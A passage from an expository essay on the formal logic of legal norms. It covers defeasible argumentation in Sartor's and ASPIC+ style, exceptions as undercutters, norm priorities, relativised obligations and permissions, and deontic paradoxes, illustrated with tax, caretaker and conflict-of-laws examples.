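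3. O E_Tom PayTax. From 1 and 2 by defeasible modus ponens.

Only n2 could produce an undercutter, and it requires both BoughtEarly(Tom) and LivedIn(Tom). Tom bought early, but C contains ¬LivedIn(Tom), so Ann can't build the undercutter. Line 3 has no defeaters and is justified in the first round.

No line of this argument uses the fact ¬LivedIn(Tom). If Ann deleted it from C, or had never asked Tom about it, she would get the same result. An exception is blocked whether its condition is known to be false or is just missing from C, so the result is only as reliable as the preceding search for facts.

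Suppose another client, Luca, sold a house that he had bought ten years earlier and had lived in ever since. The argument for his duty starts out like Tom's, but now Ann can build the undercutter:

4. SellsHouse(Luca). This is a fact.
5. SellsHouse(Luca) ⇒ O E_Luca PayTax. From n1 by specification.
6. O E_Luca PayTax. From 4 and 5 by defeasible modus ponens.
7. BoughtEarly(Luca) ∧ LivedIn(Luca). From two facts by propositional logic.
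8. BoughtEarly(Luca) ∧ LivedIn(Luca) ⇒ (SellsHouse(Luca) ⇏ O E_Luca PayTax). From n2 by specification.
9. SellsHouse(Luca) ⇏ O E_Luca PayTax. From 7 and 8 by defeasible modus ponens.
10. ¬r, where r is the step from 4 and 5 to 6. From 9 by undercutting.

Line 10 is justified and overrules line 6, so Luca has no duty to pay. Tom's argument is unaffected, because the step to line 3 has a different name. This is why the agent should apply n1 to a particular person before drawing the conclusion about the tax. If it gave every use of n1 the same name, Luca's exemption would also remove Tom's duty to pay.

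Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Imagine that the code withheld the exemption from people who deal in houses for a living:

n3: Dealer(x) ⇒ (BoughtEarly(x) ∧ LivedIn(x) ⇏ (SellsHouse(x) ⇏ O E_x PayTax))

If Luca were a dealer, n3 would undercut line 9. Line 10, which depends on line 9, would then be defeated too, and line 6 would be justified after all, like b in the abstract example.

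For Luca as he is, Ann can show that nothing supports a duty to pay, but she can't derive ¬O E_Luca PayTax, because an undercutter takes an argument away without supporting the opposite conclusion. If another norm, say one on tax certificates, applied only to people who didn't have to pay the tax, she would need a further norm to establish that Luca was one of them. Prakken and Sartor include such a norm in an example from contract law, where an offer and an acceptance make a binding contract unless the person accepting was insane. One norm blocks the general rule if the person was insane, and another implies that the contract isn't binding.

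### Why norms are premises

Ann's arguments include her norms as lines, alongside the facts. According to Prakken and Sartor's *Formalising arguments about norms* (2013), most researchers who modelled legal systems using arguments instead made each norm an inference rule. Norm n1 would then allow O E_x PayTax to be inferred directly from SellsHouse(x), and the argument for Tom's duty would be one line shorter.

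Prakken and Sartor object that inference rules are generally fixed in advance, whereas people argue about which norms exist. A lawyer may support a norm by citing a statute or a precedent, by interpreting one, or by drawing an analogy with a norm that everyone accepts. Since the conclusion of an argument can be a formula but not an inference rule, representing norms as formulas lets the agent conclude that a norm is valid and then use it in the next step of the same argument.

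An agent that deals with several institutions can also reuse the rules in the table at the start, because they contain nothing about taxes or houses. When it moves from the tax code to a university's regulations, it keeps these rules and replaces N.

Sartor's simplified model provides only part of this benefit. It has no undermining, so if someone puts n1 directly into N, no argument can attack it, however doubtful it is. To leave a norm open to dispute, the agent has to derive it by a defeasible step from something else, such as the fact that the legislator enacted it. A designer could also go back to full ASPIC+, where arguments can attack ordinary premises but not axioms.

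### When two norms conflict

The drafter of n2 knew about n1 and limited it. Norms often conflict without any such link, particularly if different authorities wrote them or years passed in between. In their review, Prakken and Sartor describe a tax on transactions in derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. A later regulation frees derivatives that serve as a hedge against risk, but doesn't repeal any part of the tax. Simplified, the two norms are:

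m1: SellsDerivative(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax

m2: SellsHedge(x) ⇒ ¬O E_x PayTax

A company that sells a hedge has also sold a derivative, so both norms apply to it. In Sartor's model neither norm prevails, as in the abstract example without d, but any tax lawyer would say that the company owes nothing.

In practice, the stand-off works as an exemption, because an agent whose policy is Int_j(A | O_N A) pays only if it can establish that N requires it to, and here it can't. This happens to be the right outcome for the hedge. But if a town's regulation exempted hedges from the tax and a national statute then explicitly taxed them, the agent would again find no justified duty and wouldn't pay, even though the statute outranks the regulation.

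One solution is to rewrite m2 as an undercutter of m1, in the style of n2. But someone has to do this for every pair of norms that could conflict, and even a base of 100 norms has 4,950 pairs to check.

ASPIC+ handles the conflict with priorities. If m2 is the stronger norm, written m1 < m2, the argument from m2 defeats the argument from m1 and not the other way round. Lawyers commonly prefer the norm from the higher authority, the later norm, or the more specific one. Here m2 is later, and it is also more specific because hedges are only one kind of derivative.

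These criteria can conflict, for example if an old norm covers hedges and a new one covers all financial contracts. Prakken and Sartor point out that someone then has to decide on legal grounds which criterion prevails, so a fixed ranking isn't enough. They and others therefore developed logics in which a priority is the conclusion of an argument. The agent might argue for m1 < m2 because m2 is later, and someone else might argue against that priority.

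Priorities have no effect on undercutters, which succeed however weak they are. If a town council passed a regulation in the form of n2 that exempted its own residents from a national tax, the regulation would disable the tax statute however the two were ranked. Whoever represents the norms should therefore write an exception as an undercutter only if its author had the power to limit the norm in question. Otherwise, they should add the exception to N as an ordinary conflicting norm with a low rank.

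### Comparing arguments with several norms

Some arguments use more than one norm, so the agent needs a way to turn a ranking of norms into a ranking of arguments. In an example from the ASPIC+ tutorial, a professor snores in the university library. One norm counts snoring as misbehaviour, another denies access to people who misbehave, and a third guarantees access to professors. The norm on denying access ranks highest, followed by the norm on professors and then the norm on snoring.

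Under the last-link principle, the agent compares only the last defeasible norm in each argument. The norm on denying access outranks the norm on professors, so the library may turn the professor away. Under the weakest-link principle, the agent compares the weakest part of each argument. The case against the professor depends on the norm on snoring, which is weaker than the norm on professors, so he keeps his access.

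The tutorial reports the view that last link is right for legal and other normative rules. The conflict is between the two norms on access, and the norm on snoring only settles what counts as misbehaviour. Weakest link seems better for empirical generalisations. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish and so probably likes whisky, but a fitness enthusiast probably doesn't. If a man is both, doubt about whether he is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that he likes whisky.

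This is convincing as long as a norm's rank reflects its authority. If the norm on snoring instead ranked low because it was a dubious reading of "misbehave", that would be a reason to doubt that the professor misbehaved at all, and his case would look more like the whisky example.

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Corporal O'Reilly to show how much depends on the choice. A captain orders that the heating be on in winter, a major orders that the window be shut in winter, and a colonel orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. The colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain. Under last link, O'Reilly should turn on the heating and open the window. Under weakest link, he should turn on the heating and keep the window shut, which disobeys the colonel. Under a third procedure, he starts with the highest-ranking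 order and adds each lower one only if it is consistent with those he has already kept. He keeps the colonel's and the major's orders and drops the captain's, so he only has to keep the window shut. This looks like the best advice of the three, since he disobeys only the lowest-ranking officer.

All three answers depend on the assumption that a duty to turn on the heating is enough to trigger the colonel's order. In Sartor's notation it isn't, because O E_O'Reilly HeatingOn doesn't entail HeatingOn. On a winter morning with the heating off, O'Reilly has two compatible duties, to turn it on and to keep the window shut. The colonel's order conflicts with the major's only once the heating is on. Each side then has one norm, and the colonel's wins under both last link and weakest link. In Sartor's system, then, the choice between the two principles matters mainly for chains like the one in the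 library, where one norm determines what counts as meeting another's condition. O'Reilly still has a planning problem, because obeying the captain creates a situation in which he must disobey the major.

### Two clashing obligations

A reasoner can follow all these definitions and still produce nonsense. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed four requirements that the set of accepted arguments should meet:

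- Subargument closure: the set contains every subargument of each argument in it.
- Closure under strict rules: whatever follows strictly from accepted conclusions is also an accepted conclusion.
- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions have the form φ and ¬φ.
- Indirect consistency: this remains true after one adds everything that follows strictly from the accepted conclusions.

Suppose the rules of a building require the caretaker, Eva, to open the side door during a fire alarm, and forbid her to open it at night. The alarm goes off at two in the morning. The agent builds two arguments:

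B1: O E_Eva Open, from the norm on alarms.

B2: O ¬E_Eva Open, from the norm on nights.

Eva can't do both, but B1 and B2 don't attack each other, because neither conclusion is the negation of the other. The negation of B1's conclusion is "It is not obligatory to open the door", which B2 doesn't conclude. If the agent stops here, both arguments are justified, and their conclusions even pass the test of direct consistency.

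The missing link is Oφ → Pφ, the theorem that whatever is obligatory is permitted. With it, Sartor's strict rules allow two more arguments:

B3: ¬O ¬E_Eva Open, from B1. Since she must open the door, she isn't forbidden to.

B4: ¬O E_Eva Open, from B2. Since she is forbidden to open it, she isn't obliged to.

B3 rebuts B2, and B4 rebuts B1. Without priorities between the norms, neither duty is justified. If the norm on alarms has priority, B3 defeats B2 and with it B4, so Eva has to open the door.

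The agent needs both strict steps. Suppose a programmer included the one that leads to B4 but forgot the one that leads to B3. With the same priority, B4 attacks B1 but is too weak to defeat it, and nothing attacks B2 or B4. The agent therefore accepts all three arguments and concludes both that Eva must open the door and that she doesn't have to.

ASPIC+ prevents this by requiring the strict rules to be closed under transposition, meaning that for every strict rule from φ to ψ, there must be one from ¬ψ to ¬φ. According to the tutorial, Modgil and Prakken proved that all four requirements hold if the strict rules meet this condition, the axioms are consistent and the ordering of arguments is "reasonable", a technical condition that both last link and weakest link satisfy. A system that includes full classical logic needn't list the transposed rules, because whenever ψ follows from φ in classical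 logic, ¬φ also follows from ¬ψ.

The condition on axioms needs care in Sartor's model because nobody can attack a premise. In one example, he enters the general ban on damaging others as the bare formula O ¬E_x Damaged(y). An exception for self-defence could then never defeat the ban, and two conflicting duties written this way would make the premises inconsistent. Writing the ban as a norm whose condition ⊤ is always true, ⊤ ⇒ O ¬E_x Damaged(y), avoids both problems, and Sartor's definition of a norm allows it.

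The classical principle that everything follows from a contradiction causes one more problem, which the four requirements don't prevent. In the abstract example, the agent could combine A3, which concludes b, with A6, which concludes ¬b, and derive r, the claim that the step to A6 is allowed. This new argument rebuts A10. A10 also defeats the new argument, which contains A6, but grounded semantics leaves two arguments undecided when they defeat each other. A6 is then no longer overruled, and b is no longer justified. In the same way, an unresolved conflict between two parking rules would yield an argument against Tom's duty to pay his tax. The agent's conclusions would still be consistent, but it would reach hardly any. In a model without priorities, the agent can avoid this if, before starting the procedure, it discards every argument that contains a contradiction among its own steps, which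 preserves Sartor's results for b and for Tom.

### Norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic avoids most of these difficulties with a simpler language. In the version that Governatori and colleagues turned into an argumentation system, formulas are single statements such as PayTax, their negations, and obligations and permissions of these. The logic has no general rule by which anything follows from a contradiction. O PayTax and O ¬PayTax attack each other by definition, as do O PayTax and the permission P ¬PayTax, so no strict step is needed to derive the conflict.

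Each norm is a labelled rule whose arrow marks it as a constitutive rule (⇒c), an obligation rule (⇒O) or a permission rule (⇒P). Another kind of rule, the defeater, can block a conclusion but can't support one that other arguments build on. The house-sale case needs one obligation rule, SellsHouse ⇒O PayTax, and a defeater for sellers who bought early and lived in the house. If the legislator meant to give those sellers an explicit permission not to pay, a permission rule would replace the defeater.

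An obligation rule can also state what is due if someone violates the primary duty. Using the operator ⊗, one could write a library's rule as

Borrowed ⇒O ReturnOnTime ⊗ PayFine

Sartor would need one norm requiring a borrower to return a book on time and another requiring her to pay a fine if it's established that she didn't.

The logic handles conflicts between rules with a superiority relation, which serves the same purpose as < in ASPIC+. A designer can use it to give precedence to the higher, later or more specific norm. Governatori and colleagues leave it out of their definitions because earlier work had shown that a set of rules can be rewritten without it and still yield the same conclusions. If this result carries over to Sartor's model, omitting priorities makes the model less convenient more than it limits what the model can express. The inconvenience still matters, because the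 agent would have to redo the rewriting whenever a new norm conflicted with an old one.

The simpler language also has limits. The designer can't write a rule that requires a seller of faulty goods to either repair or replace them without inventing a single term for "repairs or replaces" and adding rules that say what counts as doing so. Because norms are rules of the logic, the agent also can't derive a new norm in the middle of an argument. Prakken and Sartor made norms premises to allow this. Defeasible deontic logic is probably the better tool for a rule book whose contents nobody disputes, but an agent that also has to argue about which norms belong to the system needs Sartor's approach or something like it.

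## Obligations relative to a system

Ann told Tom that, according to the tax code, he had to pay. Sartor defines answers of this kind as follows:

O_{C,N} A if and only if (C, N) |~ O A

A is obligatory relative to system N and circumstances C exactly when C and N support a justified argument for that obligation. If C contains the true facts, one can omit C and write O_N A, the form that appeared in John's policy. Square brackets mark conclusions other than obligations as relative to N and C. For example, [E_John Damaged(Tom)]_{C,N} means that, according to N, John has damaged Tom in circumstances C.

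C can also describe a situation that hasn't arisen. If Tom had asked before selling, Ann could have added SellsHouse(Tom) to the facts and warned him that he would owe the tax.

The definition also depends on how the agent decides which arguments are justified. Two agents with the same C and N can disagree about O_{C,N} A if one ranks norms by authority and the other uses no ranking. Sartor treats this method as fixed, which is reasonable as long as everyone in the conversation uses the same one.

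### Issuing a norm and reporting one

The two sides of the definition use "obligatory" differently. O A is a conclusion in the language of the norms, whereas O_{C,N} A is a claim about what the norms imply. The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin called claims of the second kind normative propositions and, as Prakken and Sartor explain, gave them a separate logic built on the logic of norms.

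When Ann, an adviser, tells Tom "You must pay", she is describing a duty under the tax code. A legislator can use the same words to create one. If Ann has overlooked an exemption, her statement is false and Tom owes nothing. Whether it is true depends on the code and the facts, so she can say it even if she believes that nobody should tax capital gains.

If Tom asks for an explanation, Ann might answer with a generalisation:

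SellsHouse(x) ∧ ¬LivedIn(x) → O_L E_x PayTax

Ann's statement means that, according to the law L, anyone who sells a house without having lived in it must pay. No norm in L says this. Ann has summarised what the main rule and the exemption together imply, and her summary would become false if the legislator enacted another exemption, even though both norms would remain in force. An agent that had saved the summary in its norm base as if it were a norm would go on applying it after it became false.

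Normative propositions also help with Jørgensen's dilemma, an old objection to any logic of norms. Logic is usually explained in terms of truth, but a norm such as "Pay the tax" is neither true nor false. *Logical Models for Private International Law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2024) lists several replies. One concedes the point and applies logic only to normative propositions, which do have truth values. Sartor needs a second reply from the list as well, because his definition of O_{C,N} A relies on arguments that have norms among their premises. According to this reply, logical consequence can be defined by rules for moving from one formula to another, without appeal to truth, as it is in his argumentation system.

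The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen objected that a particular norm such as "Tom must pay" is valid only if someone with the power to issue it has done so, not because it follows from a general norm. Ann can accept this, because she claims that the tax code supports the conclusion, not that her reasoning has added a norm to the code.

### The injury example

The seven-line argument about John established that his injuring Tom counts as damaging him and that he must compensate him. In the new notation, the duty is O_{C,N} E_John Compensated(Tom). Sartor's full example also contains a ban on damaging others:

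x ≠ y ⇒ O ¬E_x Damaged(y)

The condition x ≠ y leaves out people who damage themselves. John and Tom are different people, so the ban yields O ¬E_John Damaged(Tom). Nothing attacks this conclusion or the earlier one, E_John Damaged(Tom), so both are justified, and together they give the violation. In Sartor's definition, an obligation is violated in C if and only if C and N support both the obligation and the statement that the agent has not met it:

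(C, N) |~ O A ∧ ¬A

Here A is ¬E_John Damaged(Tom). N forbids damaging people but doesn't mention injuries, so John's act is a violation only because injuring counts as damaging. An agent that looked up the prohibition but missed the definition would think John had done nothing wrong.

The ban and the conclusion that John damaged Tom don't attack each other, because an obligation doesn't imply that people will comply with it. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, use the term "normative wishful thinking" for inferring facts from obligations, such as concluding that someone will review a paper because he has to. They require that adding obligations or permissions to a system never change the facts, including institutional facts such as who counts as a student. Sartor's example meets this requirement, because removing the ban would remove the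 violation but not the damage.

The agent can't tell from the facts whether John has also violated his duty to compensate Tom. A violation would require ¬E_John Compensated(Tom), and C contains nothing about payment. The definition also has no deadlines, so if the agent adds that John hasn't paid yet, it must conclude that he is in violation, even an hour after the injury. A usable version would have to record when each duty is due.

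### Permitted, or just not forbidden?

A visitor who asks whether she may smoke somewhere could be asking whether a norm allows it or whether any norm forbids it. Following Alchourrón and Bulygin, Prakken and Sartor distinguish strong permission, which follows from the system, from weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition:

- Strong permission: (C, N) |~ P A
- Weak permission: it is not the case that (C, N) |~ O ¬A

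Sartor defines relativised permission, P_{C,N} A, as strong permission. Since P A means ¬O ¬A, strong permission requires the agent to derive that A isn't forbidden (¬O ¬A), whereas weak permission requires only that it fail to derive that A is forbidden (O ¬A). If the justified conclusions are consistent, strong permission implies weak permission, but not the other way round.

Luca, the exempt seller, no longer has a duty to pay, but he has only a weak permission not to pay. A strong permission would be P ¬E_Luca PayTax, which is equivalent to ¬O E_Luca PayTax, the formula that Ann couldn't derive from the exemption.

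This matters if someone else regulates the same act later. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite an observation of Bulygin's that once a higher authority has permitted something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. Suppose a town council tries to make all local sellers pay the tax after all:

SellsInTown(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax

The exemption blocks only the step from SellsHouse(Luca) to the duty, so the council's norm gives Luca a new duty that nothing attacks. If the legislator had instead written a permission, with ¬O E_x PayTax as its consequence, the permission would also have rebutted the council's norm and, with priorities, defeated it.

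A ban can block a permission that conflicts with it, but not an undercutter that makes the ban inapplicable. *An ASPIC-based legal argumentation framework for deontic reasoning*, by van der Torre and Villata, gives an example with three norms. One forbids smoking in closed spaces, another makes that ban inapplicable in private spaces, and a third permits smoking for medical need. Tom is in a private space, so the ban doesn't apply to him. Mary is in a closed space and has a medical need. Her permission and the ban rebut each other, and without priorities neither is justified. So she has only a weak permission, like Tom, although the drafter meant to give her a strong one. A drafter who wants both kinds of protection should write an undercutter to disable the ban and a permission to guard against later ones.

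Weak permission also covers two situations that an adviser should distinguish: N may contain nothing about an act, or its norms may conflict. They conflict for Eva, the caretaker with the fire alarm at night. Without priorities, she has a weak permission to open the side door and a weak permission to leave it shut. Telling her that she may do as she likes would be correct by the definition but dangerously misleading, so the agent should report the conflict.

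### One act under two systems

Sartor's examples of rival systems come from religious law. Canon law forbids contraception and counts any act meant to make sex unfruitful as artificial contraception, so it forbids a woman to take the pill for that purpose. Islamic law forbids John to receive interest on a loan. The state whose law also applies to him may let him charge it. Both of these can then be true:

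O_Islamic ¬E_John ReceivesInterest

P_State E_John ReceivesInterest

A prohibition in one system of norms and a permission in another don't contradict each other, because each applies only relative to its own system. If a programmer put both sets of norms into one rule base, the prohibition and the permission would rebut each other and the agent could report neither. Separate rule bases also let the agent collect different facts for each system. For instance, the purpose of taking the contraceptive pill matters under canon law, while under another system it might matter only whether a doctor prescribed it.

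John can satisfy both systems by not charging interest. Pigozzi and van der Torre give an example of a Chinese citizen who can't satisfy both systems that apply to her. The university she is applying to requires a certified photocopy of her passport, but in the example, Chinese law forbids her to provide one. Relativised obligations describe her position accurately, but they don't tell her what to do. If her policy is to comply with each system, she will have two intentions that she can't carry out together.

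Sartor leaves reasoning with several systems to future work. The applicant could rank the systems, but no logic determines the ranking. Before ranking them, she should check whether either system has a rule that allows for the other, such as a university exception for documents that an applicant can't lawfully supply.

### When one system refers to another

National legal systems take account of each other through private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts decide a case involving more than one country and which country's law they apply. Sartor and Phan Minh Dung had already modelled these rules in 2011. In one of their examples, an Italian spaghetti maker fails to deliver to a British buyer because bad weather delayed its flour supply. The contract specifies US law. Under the conventions they use, the buyer has to sue in Italy, but the Italian judge must apply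 US law. As they describe the two laws, the company must pay damages under US law but would owe nothing under Italian law.

They divide each country's law into modules, which are separate norm bases that can query one another. The judge's reasoning has four steps:

1. Ask the Italian module on jurisdiction whether Italian courts can hear the case.
2. Ask the module on competence whether this particular court can.
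3. Ask the module on applicable law which country's law governs the contract.
4. Send the facts to that country's module of substantive law and adopt its answer.

The last step uses a relativised conclusion, [Liable(Company)]_{C,US}, as a premise in Italian reasoning. Sartor's later definition doesn't allow this by itself, because it treats such conclusions as statements about a system and not as formulas that a norm can contain. Queries between modules make this use possible. The American norms never enter the Italian base, so they can't conflict with Italian norms on contracts.

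Dung and Sartor let a module answer "yes" if the conclusion is credulously justified. They reason that if a country's lawyers disagree about whether liability requires fault, the judge should learn that liability is possible, not just that nobody has established it. But two incompatible conclusions can then both get a "yes", so an agent using this method should check whether the opposite conclusion gets one too.

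Circular references would be another problem, since Italian law might refer a case to a country whose law refers it back, which lawyers call *renvoi*. Dung and Sartor avoid this by ranking the modules and letting each module query only those ranked below it. That fits contracts, where the convention in their example excludes further references, but not areas of law where courts must follow such references.

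Rotolo and Sartor later qualified the claim that choosing one system sets conflicts aside. Both *renvoi* and a country's constitution can bring them back. In their example, the party that failed to perform is a public body whose official acted in good faith, and the Italian constitution arguably shields the official from liability. An Italian judge can hardly ignore that constitution when applying US law. Courts can also refuse to apply foreign law that violates their own country's public policy.

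Rotolo and Sartor therefore return to defeasible reasoning over norms from several systems. They label each norm's arrow with its system, such as ⇒_ITA or ⇒_USA, and rank the American norms above the Italian ones if US law governs the case. If Italian constitutional norms also apply, they suggest drawing no conclusion. This handles the exception, but it puts all the norms in one base, where norms from any two systems can conflict. It seems simpler to keep the modules and make the last step, adopting the foreign answer, defeasible, so that an Italian norm on public policy can undercut it.

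The modular approach has a working implementation. In *Modular logic argumentation in Arg-tuProlog* (2022), Calegari, Contissa and colleagues ran examples from several countries' private international law on their argumentation tool.

### Ross's paradox

Sartor's definition depends on the logic that governs O. He suggests standard deontic logic but doesn't insist on it. In that logic, if φ logically implies ψ, then O φ implies O ψ, which has some strange consequences. Posting a letter implies posting it or burning it, so a duty to post the letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, after the legal philosopher Alf Ross. In Prakken and Sartor's version, a debtor who must pay his creditor must also pay him or punch him.

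The usual reply is that the logic works out what it takes to comply with existing norms and doesn't create new ones. Anyone who complies by posting the letter has posted it or burned it. The statement that he has to post or burn the letter can be true even though it would mislead someone who was told nothing else, since listeners expect to hear everything they need in order to comply. Prakken and Sartor add that the inference is useless in practice, because a judge would hold the man who burned the letter liable for not posting it.

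This is a good defence of the logic, though a program might still treat "post or burn" as a separate duty and count it as done once the letter is burned. Sartor's definition helps here because it covers only duties to bring something about or not to bring it about, and "j posts the letter or j burns it" has neither form. His logic of action also doesn't let the agent infer from "j brings it about that φ" that j brings it about that φ or ψ, so the disjunction can't be derived that way either.

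Van der Torre and Villata use a simpler language in which O can apply only to an atomic statement or its negation, which makes the paradox impossible to express. But the restriction also blocks some useful inferences of the same type. For example, a caretaker who must see to it that a door is open must not see to it that it isn't, since nobody can bring about both. Without the logic behind this inference, someone would have to write down the prohibition separately.

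### Duties that arise from violations

John's duty to compensate Tom is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it applies because he has violated another obligation. Such duties are common in law but hard to express in standard deontic logic. The classic test is a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, state roughly like this:

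1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". A natural translation is O g, O(g → t), ¬g → O ¬t and ¬g. The first two imply O t and the last two imply O ¬t, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. Rewriting the second sentence as g → O t removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from ¬g. Rewriting the third as O(¬g → ¬t) makes it follow from O g.

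Sartor's defeasible norms pass this test. The norms are ⊤ ⇒ O g, g ⇒ O t and ¬g ⇒ O ¬t, and C contains ¬g. The agent concludes that the man ought to go, has violated this duty, and ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The norm g ⇒ O t has no effect because its condition is false.

The paradox of the gentle murderer is harder. One norm forbids killing, and another requires anyone who kills to do it gently. Suppose Max kills someone. Killing gently implies killing, so by the same principle that produced Ross's paradox, a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill, which conflicts with the ban. In Sartor's model, the two norms rebut each other and the agent can establish neither duty, so Max's crime no longer counts as a violation. Giving one norm priority over the other doesn't help, because the weaker one then disappears.

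Dyadic deontic logic, a standard reply, ranks situations from best to worst. Here not killing comes first, then killing gently, then killing cruelly. O(ψ | φ), "ψ is obligatory given φ", is true if ψ holds in all the best situations in which φ holds. Not killing is then obligatory in general, and killing gently is obligatory given that one kills. But the agent can't infer a plain duty O ψ from O(ψ | φ) and the fact φ in this logic, and someone who asks for advice wants to know their plain duty.

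Prakken and Sartor reply that the law doesn't contain the troublesome norm, only a duty not to kill and a more severe punishment for cruel killings. This is convincing for criminal law but less so for the private rule books that Sartor's account also covers. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention Prakken and Marek Sergot's example of holiday cottage regulations that forbid fences and add that any fence must be white. A duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, so the rules conflict here too.

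The person who represents the rules can avoid a conflict between banning fences and requiring a white one by forbidding the worse option instead of requiring the lesser wrong. The second rule then says that if there is a fence, the owner must not have one of any colour other than white. This is consistent with the general ban, since a ban on all fences already implies a ban on red ones. An owner with a white fence then violates one norm, and an owner with a red fence violates two.

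### Can one duty trigger another?

Before the man in Chisholm's example has decided anything, we might be tempted to conclude that he ought to tell his neighbours, because he ought to go and people who go ought to tell. This inference, called deontic detachment, derives O c from O b and b ⇒ O c, without requiring b to be a fact. Factual detachment derives O c from b itself and b ⇒ O c.

Van der Torre and Villata added an obligation operator, O, to the argumentation system that Prakken and Sartor published in 2013. That system wrote duties as ordinary statements, so a duty could satisfy the condition of the next norm, but its notation did not distinguish what was the case from what ought to be. Adding O made this distinction but removed deontic detachment, so from a, a ⇒ O b and b ⇒ O c, the agent can derive O b but not O c. Van der Torre and Villata restored deontic detachment with a modified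 modus ponens that treats a norm's condition b as satisfied if the agent has established either b or O b.

The case for deontic detachment is that without it, the agent may miss its chance to comply fully. If the man has to help tomorrow and says nothing today, he can no longer do everything the norms require. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018) quote a counterexample from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't follow that you ought to eat heartily, since you may not be exercising at all.

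The inference is even riskier when the duties belong to different people. Suppose a seller must deliver a machine, and the buyer must pay if the seller delivers. With deontic detachment, the buyer would have to pay even if the machine never arrived.

The modified rule also spoils the solution to Chisholm's puzzle. When the man stays at home, the rule yields O t from his duty to go, while the fact that he isn't going yields O ¬t. These conclusions rebut each other, so the agent no longer has an answer. A designer who wants the modified rule should at least block it once the agent knows that someone has violated the first duty.

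Sartor's definition offers another way to get the useful part of the inference, because C can describe a hypothetical situation. The man can ask what N requires of him as things stand and learn that he ought to go. If he plans to go, he can add g to the facts and ask again:

O_{C ∪ {g},N} t

He learns from this that he must tell his neighbours if he goes, so he can call them today. Someone who plans to exercise can find out about meals the same way, and the buyer learns that payment is due on delivery. None of them has to assume that a duty has been met just because it exists.

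## Working with partial knowledge of norms and facts

Whether Tom has a duty under the law L depends on all of L and on the true facts, but Ann needed only two norms and two questions to reach a correct answer.

### The adviser's search as a procedure

An artificial agent could do what Ann did by starting from the duty in question, O E_Tom PayTax, and working backwards:

1. Find the norms that have this duty as their consequence. Ann finds n1, the tax on house sales.
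2. For each norm found, look for norms that would stop it from applying and for norms with a conflicting consequence. Ann finds n2, the exemption.
3. Repeat step 2 for the new norms, and look up any norm that defines a term in their conditions. Stop when the search turns up nothing new.
4. List the conditions that no norm establishes. These are the questions of fact.
5. Ask these questions for as long as an answer could still change the result.
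6. Build the arguments and work out which are justified.

A program may lack Ann's vague memory that there were exceptions, so it should carry out step 2 for every norm it uses.

Ann can ignore almost all of L because, under grounded semantics, an argument's status depends only on its defeaters, their defeaters, and so on. A norm on registering ships can't enter that chain, so leaving it out doesn't change the result. If steps 1 to 3 find every norm that can enter the chain, Ann's fragment gives the same answer as the whole of L. Finding them all is hard in practice because an exemption may be in another statute and use different words, so that a search for "house" and "income tax" misses it.

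Step 4 depends on Sartor's definition of relevant facts, which are those that support an argument for the obligation or for a defeater of such an argument. SellsHouse(Tom) supports the argument for the obligation, and BoughtEarly(Tom) and LivedIn(Tom) together support the defeater. Taken literally, the definition leaves out the fact that decided Tom's case, that he never lived in the house, because this fact only rules out the defeater and isn't a premise of either argument. Yet Sartor includes it when he writes out Tom's case, and leaves out the date of purchase. The definition works better when applied to questions, so that a question is relevant if at least one possible answer would support such an argument. Whether Tom lived in the house is then a relevant question whatever he replies. If Ann had asked it first, she wouldn't have needed the date of purchase.

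### When the missing piece is a norm

Luca qualifies for the exemption. In this example, the code also contains n3, the norm that denies the exemption to dealers in houses. The table shows how the result changes as the agent finds more of the code, both for Luca as he is and for Luca if he were a dealer.

| Norms found | Luca, not a dealer | Luca, a dealer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n1 | must pay (wrong) | must pay (right) |
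| n1, n2 | no duty (right) | no duty (wrong) |
| n1, n2, n3 | no duty (right) | must pay (right) |

In the last column, finding n2 turns a right answer into a wrong one. So the number of norms an agent has found is a poor guide to how reliable its answer is. A better guide is whether the agent has finished looking for exceptions to each norm it relies on, including any norms that are themselves exceptions.

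An agent that doesn't know a norm also doesn't know to ask for the facts that the norm depends on. If it knows only n1, it has no reason to ask Luca where he lived. It can get a true answer to every question relevant to n1 and still wrongly tell him to pay.

If N′ is the fragment of N that the agent has found, its reasoning establishes O_{C,N′} E_Luca PayTax, meaning that Luca has a duty under N′ to pay the tax. To conclude that he has the same duty under N, the agent must also assume that N′ contains every norm in N that bears on the question. That assumption is about the agent's own search, so an honest answer would include what the agent did and didn't check: "You have to pay, according to the tax code as of March; I did not check the regulations."

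### When the missing piece is a fact

Now suppose the agent has all three norms but never asks Luca whether he lived in the house. Without the fact LivedIn(Luca), it can't build the undercutter, so it concludes that the duty applies even though Luca owes nothing.

The law itself often works with such a default. Prakken, in *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation*, shows how to write it with negation as failure, a device from logic programming. The formula ~A holds if the program can't prove A, which is weaker than proving that A is false. In this style, the two tax norms become:

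SellsHouse(x) ∧ ~Exception(n1, x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax

BoughtEarly(x) ∧ LivedIn(x) ⇒ Exception(n1, x)

Because LivedIn(Luca) is missing, the program can't prove Exception(n1, Luca), so it concludes that he must pay. Marek Sergot and colleagues, who wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, discussed how well the device suits legislation. According to Prakken and Sartor, they anticipated later debates about the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody proves a fact.

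A drafter can shift this burden by moving a condition from the exemption to the main rule. Suppose the code taxed only sellers who had not lived in the house, and required proof of that:

SellsHouse(x) ∧ ¬LivedIn(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax

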